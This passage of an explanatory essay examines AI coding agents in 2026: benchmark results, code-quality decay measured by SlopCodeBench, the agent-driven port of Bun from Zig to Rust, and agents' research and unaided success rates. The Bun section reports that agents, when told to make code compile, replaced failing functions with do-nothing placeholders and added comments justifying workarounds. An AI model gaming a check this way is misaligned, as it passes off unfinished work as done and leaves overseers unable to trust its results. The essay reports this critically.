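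In November, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on version 2.0, the highest score in the company's comparison. GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8% and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 41.1%. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, points out that Fable ran at its second-highest effort setting and Carbon at a medium one. Fable scored lower at its maximum setting, where it cost an average of $44.70 per task.

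Cognition sells a coding agent, so it has a stake in how people see the subject, though it is hard to say whether that would raise or lower the scores. It is keeping the tasks private to avoid contamination, so outsiders cannot check whether the maintainers' criteria are reasonable. Lu and colleagues state that FrontierCode misjudges 81% fewer solutions than other leading benchmarks, but elsewhere in the announcement the 81% refers only to wrong solutions that pass.

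The same two models also lead a separate benchmark with tasks like version 2.0's. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) describes 100 change requests that practising engineers wrote for 87 open-source projects. The typical request is 148 words long, and the typical reference solution changes 471 lines. The grading has blockers and gives partial credit. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, a gap that could be due to chance. On 80 of the tasks, no model earned full credit in all five of its runs. The tasks were chosen because they were hard for current models, so these scores are weak evidence of how the models would do on ordinary requests.

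### Extending their own code

In all of these tests the agent makes one change to a project that people designed. A maintainer also has to keep working with the code afterwards, and bad design often shows only when somebody tries to add the next feature. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested this by making agents build on their own code. ("Slop" is slang for bulky, low-quality AI output.) The benchmark has 36 problems, divided into 196 steps. At each step the agent receives a new specification and the code it wrote before, but never sees the tests.

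In one problem, the agent has to write a program that searches source code, at first only in Python files. The second step adds JavaScript and C++, the third adds searches by the structure of the code, the fourth adds automatic fixes, and the fifth adds three more languages. An agent that writes Python's rules into every function at the start has to redo much of its work at steps two and five, when it could have kept each language's rules in one place and only added to them.

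None of the 15 models solved any problem from start to finish. The best, GPT-5.5, passed every test on 14.8% of the steps. This measure is strict because each step repeats the tests from earlier ones, so an early mistake can fail every later step. GPT-5.5 passed 28.1% of steps when only the new tests counted, and 66.8% when only tests of features named or shown in the specification counted.

Orlanski and colleagues also measured the quality of the code. *Verbosity* is the share of lines that are duplicated or match one of 137 wasteful patterns. *Erosion* is the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions that are already complex. It uses cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a function, which starts at 1 and rises with every `if` or loop. Each function $f$ gets a mass

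$$\text{mass}(f) = \text{complexity}(f) \times \sqrt{\text{lines}(f)}$$

and erosion is the total mass of the functions with a complexity above 10, divided by the mass of all functions. Take a program with four small functions, each with a complexity of 3 and 9 lines, and one large function with a complexity of 12 and 36 lines. The small ones have a mass of 9 each and the large one has 72, so erosion is 72/108, or 67%. The cut-off makes the measure jumpy. With a complexity of 10 instead of 12, the large function would not count and erosion would be zero.

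Orlanski and colleagues compared the agents' programs with 473 Python repositories of all sizes:

| | Agents' programs | Repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Average verbosity | 44% | 19% |
| Average erosion | 68% | 34% |
| Erosion rose over time | 77% of runs | 53% of repositories |

In one problem, Claude Opus 4.7 began by reading the program's command-line options with Python's standard module for the purpose. By the eighth step it had replaced this with code of its own, along these lines:

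```python
if arg == "--name":
    name = args[i + 1]
elif arg.startswith("--name="):
    name = arg[len("--name="):]
elif arg == "--size":
    size = args[i + 1]
elif arg.startswith("--size="):
    size = arg[len("--size="):]
# and the same pair of branches for five more options
```

The main function grew from 38 lines to 240. In 2021, Howard criticised the first Copilot for much the same habits. Snorkel AI, which funds the benchmark, describes agents that wrote a calculation in the first step of a problem and, when explicitly told to reuse it in the fifth step, often tried to write it again and got it wrong.

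The most serious objection to SlopCodeBench is that the researchers kept the code between steps but wiped everything else, including the conversation in which the agent had made its choices. *Reading the SlopCodeBench Paper* (2026) argues that the agent therefore couldn't tell deliberate design decisions from accidental ones, and patched the code because it had no basis for reorganising it. In practice, people who work this way give the agent notes on which patterns to follow and which parts to reuse, and they review the result between steps. On this view, the benchmark measures what happens when nobody supervises the design.

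That fairly describes the benchmark and the way many people use agents, but it doesn't fully excuse the agents' code. A programmer who inherits undocumented code can usually see that seven pairs of nearly identical branches should be one function, without knowing why the previous programmer wrote them.

The comparison with human repositories is weaker than the comparison between early and late steps. Most of those repositories had been maintained for years, while the agents' programs went through at most eight steps. A step in SlopCodeBench can also add far more to a program than an ordinary change adds to an established project, so quality would be expected to fall faster per step. The newest models in the study were GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, both several releases old by December 2026.

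Two other benchmarks measure decay by correctness instead of style. *SWE-CI* (Zhao, 2026) judges maintainability by whether code keeps working as an agent makes a long series of changes to a real project, 71 commits (saved changes) on average. Orlanski and colleagues object that the agent starts from a design people made, so it never faces the consequences of its own early decisions. They also cite a benchmark by Deng and colleagues in which agents build on their earlier work across 98 milestones, and pass rates fell from 80% to 38%.

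GitClear, which sells software for analysing programmers' work, has looked for the same decay in ordinary projects. Its 2025 report covers 211 million changed lines of code. Copied and pasted lines rose from 8.3% of changed lines in 2021 to 12.3% in 2024. Moved lines, often a sign of reorganising code for reuse, fell from about a quarter to under a tenth.

The timing fits the spread of Copilot, but GitClear could not tell which lines came from AI, and much else changed in the software industry in those years. Copying is also not always bad, since two functions that look alike today may need to differ later. As a partial check, in 321 repositories with enough history that Orlanski and colleagues collected, median verbosity rose by only 0.2 percentage points after January 2024 and erosion by 1.4 points. Both results can be right, because GitClear counted the lines that changed each year, while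 Orlanski and colleagues measured whole programs, in which a few years of extra copying would barely show.

### Missing ability or missing information

A maintainer's rejection of a change counts against the agent as a problem solver only if the maintainer wanted something the agent could not do, rather than something nobody had told it to do.

All the models received the same requests on FrontierCode 2.0, yet Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and Kimi K3 scored 17.7%, so missing information cannot explain the differences between them. Some of the shortfall must be a lack of ability, if ability includes inferring from the existing code what a maintainer would want. Cognition deliberately tests this with some of its criteria, which cover what it calls thoroughness. For example, a request may describe a bug in one part of the program when the same bug exists in a neighbouring part. The agent has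 all the information it needs to fix both, provided it looks. Agents that wrote insecure code and then recognised the flaw when asked had much the same weakness.

Failing other criteria has more to do with missing information. Cognition gives agents a project's written rules for testing and style, but no rule covered the multi-line warnings. A maintainer who received Opus 4.8's version from a human contributor would probably leave a one-line comment and merge the corrected version the same day. METR also found that maintainers accepted only 68% of finished human changes, which suggests that some preferences are personal and can't be learned by reading the code.

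SlopCodeBench reports a small experiment in which three OpenAI models were given a list of bad habits to avoid. GPT-5.5's average erosion fell from 49% to 21% and its verbosity from 32% to 21%, so it could write tidier code than it did by default. But it then passed every test on 9.2% of steps instead of 14.8%. Asking for security had similarly left fewer working programs. In most cases the code also still got worse from step to step, so the list did not teach the models to plan for changes they hadn't yet seen.

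Testing skilled programmers who are new to a project would help to separate the two explanations. They would get the same short request and written rules as the agents, and their first attempts would be graded by the same blockers. Lu and colleagues state that FrontierCode gives agents the same context as a human contributor, but their announcement includes no scores for human contributors. The nearest figure is METR's 68%, which comes from changes that had already passed one review.

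## 2026: whole programs and problems with no known answer

In 2026 engineers also gave agents work far larger than a pull request, such as translating whole programs into another language. Researchers used models to look for methods nobody had published. Neither kind of work looks like boilerplate, so it matters how much of each result came from the model and how much from the people directing it.

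### Porting Bun

Bun runs JavaScript programs outside the browser, and also installs packages and runs tests. Jarred Sumner wrote the first version by hand in a year, in the language Zig. Zig programmers must release memory themselves once the program has finished with it. Releasing it too early can crash the program, and forgetting to release it wastes memory. Bun kept having both problems. The language Rust releases memory automatically, and its compiler rejects ordinary code that would use memory after releasing it.

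*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents translated Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust in 11 days in May 2026. The agents ran on a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code. Anthropic makes both and has owned Bun since December 2025, so Sumner was writing about his employer's products, though he is frank about what went wrong.

The old program served as a detailed specification. An agent could read the Zig code to see how Bun should treat an unusual input. Bun's tests helped just as much. The team had written them in TypeScript, not Zig, and they test Bun from the outside, so they work whatever language Bun itself is written in. On Linux they make nearly 1.4 million checks.

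The agents therefore didn't have to decide what Bun should do. In Brooks's terms, Sumner's team had done most of the essential work before the port began. But the remaining work wasn't all clerical. Rust code has to make clear which part of a program owns each piece of memory and for how long, and the Zig code often left this unstated. The agents worked it out by tracing how the program used each field of every data structure.

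Sumner chose the method. He had the agents translate everything at once, because a gradual port would have needed temporary code to connect the two halves. He asked for a close translation that his team would recognise and left improvements for later. He spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's usual patterns in Rust, saved the conclusions as a guide for the agents, and tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448.

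At the peak, about 64 agents worked at once. One agent wrote each piece of code, two others reviewed it for faults, and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewers saw the changed code but not the writer's reasoning. One reviewer noticed that some new code, which had compiled without errors, released a block of memory that a library still needed to use.

None of the first draft worked. The compiler reported about 16,000 errors, and the agents divided them up by package. They then turned to the tests, and the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 within two days of the first full run.

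The agents made some of the same mistakes they make on small tasks. When Sumner asked them to get every package to compile, they replaced functions that had errors with placeholders that did nothing. They also wrote long comments to justify workarounds, until he told the reviewers to reject any code that needed such a comment. Early on, agents working in the same copy of the project ran commands that interfered with one another's unsaved changes.

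Sumner merged the port once every test passed on all six platforms. It still introduced 19 known faults, which the team has since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. This is a simplified version of one of them:

```
// Zig: adds the file, then checks the result
assert(graph.insert(file) == expected);

// Rust: the released version of Bun leaves this line out
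debug_assert!(graph.insert(file) == expected);
```

In Zig, `assert` is an ordinary function, so the program always adds the file. Rust's `debug_assert!` runs only in development builds. The compiler removes the whole line from the released program, including the code that adds the file. As a result, some web pages stopped updating properly while developers edited them. In another case, an agent left a placeholder value of 64 where the Zig code had used at least 2,048. This cut the number of long file names Bun could hold from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and real projects reached the limit.

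The port solved much of the original problem. In a test that bundled the same project 2,000 times, the old version ended up using 6.7 gigabytes of memory and the new one 0.6. Further work after the merge accounts for part of that reduction. The new version also ran 2–5% faster. Claude Code has run on the new version since June, which Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, confirmed by inspecting the copy on his computer.

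The port cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner estimated that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed a year. Rewrites by hand also tend to overrun, because the old program keeps gaining features that the new one needs. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how a nine-month estimate can turn into more than two years.

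Copilot's users can choose Fable 5.2, a later version of the same model, and run several agents at once. Few users have tests like Bun's or know their program as well as Sumner knew his. He monitored the agents for most of the 11 days and kept changing their instructions. Willison called the result "an extremely sophisticated piece of agentic engineering".

A port can also use a looser check. At JPMorgan Chase, Wang and Sengupta (2026, *From Translation to Superset*) used a language model to port OpenAI's terminal agent, Codex CLI, from 648,000 lines of Rust to 41,000 lines of Python. They used the new agent's scores on public benchmarks to decide what to improve. These scores measure how well the program does its main job, but they are a poor guide to whether it has kept every feature of the original.

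### Beating a published method

In *FrontierCS 2*, Mang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could improve on an existing design rather than copy it, as in a port. They wrote 48 tasks in 13 areas of computer science, from databases to robotics. For all but one, they took the code released with a paper and deleted the part that implemented the paper's main idea. The agent had to write a replacement that beat the deleted code.

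Each agent had five hours and no internet access, so it couldn't look up the paper or the original code. It could submit versions as it worked and receive a score on practice cases. At the end it chose one version, which had to meet the target for every measure in every hidden case. In one task, the new code had to generate videos at least 4% faster than the original with almost the same picture quality, so an agent that reproduced the original code from memory would have failed.

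Claude Opus 5.5 did best of the 12 models, passing 28 of the 48 tasks. No other model passed half of them. Every model failed the same 16 tasks, so Opus 5.5 passed 28 of the 32 that any model passed. Each model attempted each task only once, and a repeat could easily change these totals by a few tasks.

The best example of problem solving came from a model in the middle of the ranking. The task concerned QuarterPIR, a system for looking up a database entry without revealing to the server which one. The user's computer, the client, keeps a compact summary of the database. After each look-up it has to correct part of this summary, which requires one particular value from the server. The server sends one such value for every group of entries, because a request for only the right one would reveal which part of the database the previous look-up was in.

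A model called Muse Wonder 1.0 found a way to send two numbers instead. The client already has its own version of each group's value, and it knows the only two groups where its values can differ from the server's. Suppose there are five groups and the client knows that any difference must be in groups 2 and 4:

| Group | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client's value | 7 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 2 |
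| Server's value | 7 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 2 |

The server sends the sum of its values, which is 24, and a second sum in which it first multiplies each value by its group number, which is 64. The client works out the same two sums from its own values and gets 25 and 70. If $d_2$ and $d_4$ are the amounts to add to the client's values in groups 2 and 4, then

$$d_2 + d_4 = 24 - 25 = -1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 2d_2 + 4d_4 = 64 - 70 = -6$$

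The only solution is $d_2 = 1$ and $d_4 = -2$, so the server's value for group 4 must be 6. Two sums are enough for any number of groups, and the server still learns nothing about which value the client wanted. The real method uses different arithmetic but the same principle, which comes from RAID-6, a way of storing data so that it survives the loss of any two disks.

The technique is decades old, and a model could have read about it in many places. The hard part was seeing that it applied to private look-ups, and most people would call that solving a problem. Most of the other models also passed this task, but with much smaller savings. Mang and colleagues noticed the idea only by reading the code, because the scores didn't reflect it. GPT-6.1 Sol saved far less but scored slightly higher.

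A passing result can also make a solution look better than it is. One task was to speed up a circuit that decides which waiting packet a network device should send next. Only three models passed, and Opus 5.5 got the highest score with a very fast circuit. But its design can't handle queues as large as the original was meant to handle, and on the largest queue tested it took up the most space of the three passing designs. GPT-6 Astra narrowly failed the video task because two clips missed the quality target, although its code was faster than the original on every clip and its pictures were better on average.

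None of the models ran inside Copilot. Opus 5.5, for instance, ran in Claude Code and GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's Codex. But Copilot users can choose Fable 5.2, which did better than Opus 5.5 on FrontierCode 2.0, so they probably have access to at least as capable a model. The agents worked without human help during the five hours, but Mang and colleagues had already told them which part of the system to improve, supplied the rest in working order and defined success. Researchers normally have to do much of that themselves. Some models may also have learned from later papers that improve on the originals, which would make their solutions less inventive than they look.

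### New results in algorithms and mathematics

In FrontierCS 2, the agents knew that a good solution existed. Researchers looking for a new result often don't know whether one exists, and some now discuss their ideas with a language model. *Constant-Round Massively Parallel Algorithms for Approximate MSTs in Metric Spaces* (2026) came out of such discussions. It concerns how to connect a set of points with the least total length.

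Suppose an engineer wants to connect four villages at the lowest total price, and the possible cables are A–B for 1, B–C for 2, A–C for 3, C–D for 4 and B–D for 5. A standard method is to go through the cables from cheapest to most expensive, adding each one unless it would close a loop. The engineer adds A–B and B–C, skips A–C because those villages are already connected, and adds C–D, for a total of 7. Computer scientists call the result a *minimum spanning tree*.

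The paper presents methods for finding nearly cheapest networks by dividing the work among many computers. The computers exchange information between rounds, and the number of rounds stays the same however large the network is. The researchers developed the ideas behind two of their theorems in discussions with ChatGPT-6 Astra, and checked themselves that everything in the paper was correct and original.

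This is some evidence against the boilerplate description, because a model that could only repeat common code would have been little help with a new theorem. But it is hard to divide credit for ideas that emerge in a discussion, and the researchers knew which problem was worth trying and could tell whether an answer was right. Many programmers use Copilot's chat in a similar way, but one without the researchers' training could not easily tell a breakthrough from a plausible mistake.

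Plausible mistakes can get past experts too. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published mathematical results from an internal model that was not available in Copilot. Many of the proofs came with a formal version that a computer can check. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the next day OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others.

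### How often agents succeed unaided

Famous results are the successes that people chose to publish. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives a broader picture by estimating how often the company's agents complete staff-assigned research tasks without human help. For October 2026, the estimates were 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

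OpenAI also grouped the tasks by how long they would take a person:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

The success rate roughly doubled for the shorter tasks and nearly tripled for the longer ones. The Rundown AI points out that the mix of tasks changed, so part of the rise may come from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate, as the Cisco engineers in the 2024 study had with Copilot.

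OpenAI's 25% counts only the tasks that agents completed without human help, so the other 75% includes tasks that an agent finished after a researcher corrected it. The summary of *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) is therefore misleading when it states that agents "fail 75% of complex inference coding tasks". Copilot's users correct its work most of the time, and a tool used this way can be useful even if its unaided success rate is low.

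Neither "boilerplate generator" nor "general problem solver" explains the gap between 79% and 25% very well. Watching a training run involves reading measurements and reacting when something looks wrong, which may be routine work without being boilerplate code. Code that serves models has to be correct, very fast, and able to fit into a large existing system. Agents also did poorly on speed in other tests, which may partly explain the gap, but the success rates alone don't show the cause.

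The researchers OpenAI interviewed complained about agents' judgement and about "AI slop". They said people came up with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex had helped produce key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. These researchers are expert users working with their own company's agents, so a typical Copilot user would probably have a lower success rate on tasks of similar difficulty.

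### Results that someone can check

In the largest successes, people could check the results much more easily than they could have produced them. Bun had its tests, the agents in FrontierCS 2 got a score for each version, and a computer could check many of OpenAI's proofs. A sceptic can therefore argue that these cases are a poor guide to ordinary programming, where few projects have a million checks and a request such as "make the checkout page less confusing" has no test. The security results support this argument, since agents produced working code far more often than secure code.

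But human problem solvers also depend on checks, and we don't conclude from this that they can't solve problems. Programmers compile and test their code because they expect to make mistakes. Mathematicians check one another's proofs, and some now have a computer do it. *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026), which concerns the related problem of finding shortest routes, comes with files for Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step.

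A check also can't pick out a right answer unless the model has produced one. For most of the interview-level problems that OpenAI gave Codex in 2021, none of 1,000 attempts at each problem was correct, so even a perfect check would not have helped. Similarly, the 16 tasks in FrontierCS 2 that no model passed had the same kind of scoring as the 32 that at least one model passed. Better models, as well as better checks, must therefore account for much of the improvement since 2021.

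The sceptic has a better argument, which is that people supplied the checks. In all these cases people had already decided what would count as success, often over years. Bun's tests recorded a long series of decisions about how the program should behave. When the Bun agents only had to make the code compile, they wrote functions that did nothing, and Sumner had to notice. A programmer who starts a new product has no old version to compare with and has to work out what "correct" means along the way. If general problem solving includes that work, these successes are little evidence that agents can do it.

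Agents can do some of the checking themselves. Bun's review agents ran on the same model as the agents that wrote the code, but had different instructions and couldn't see the writers' reasoning. They caught faults that the compiler had missed. This suggests that a model can judge code better than it writes it, as Sun and colleagues found when they asked agents to look for security flaws in their own work. But Bun's reviewers could check the Rust code against the Zig code, and 19 faults still got past both them and the tests.
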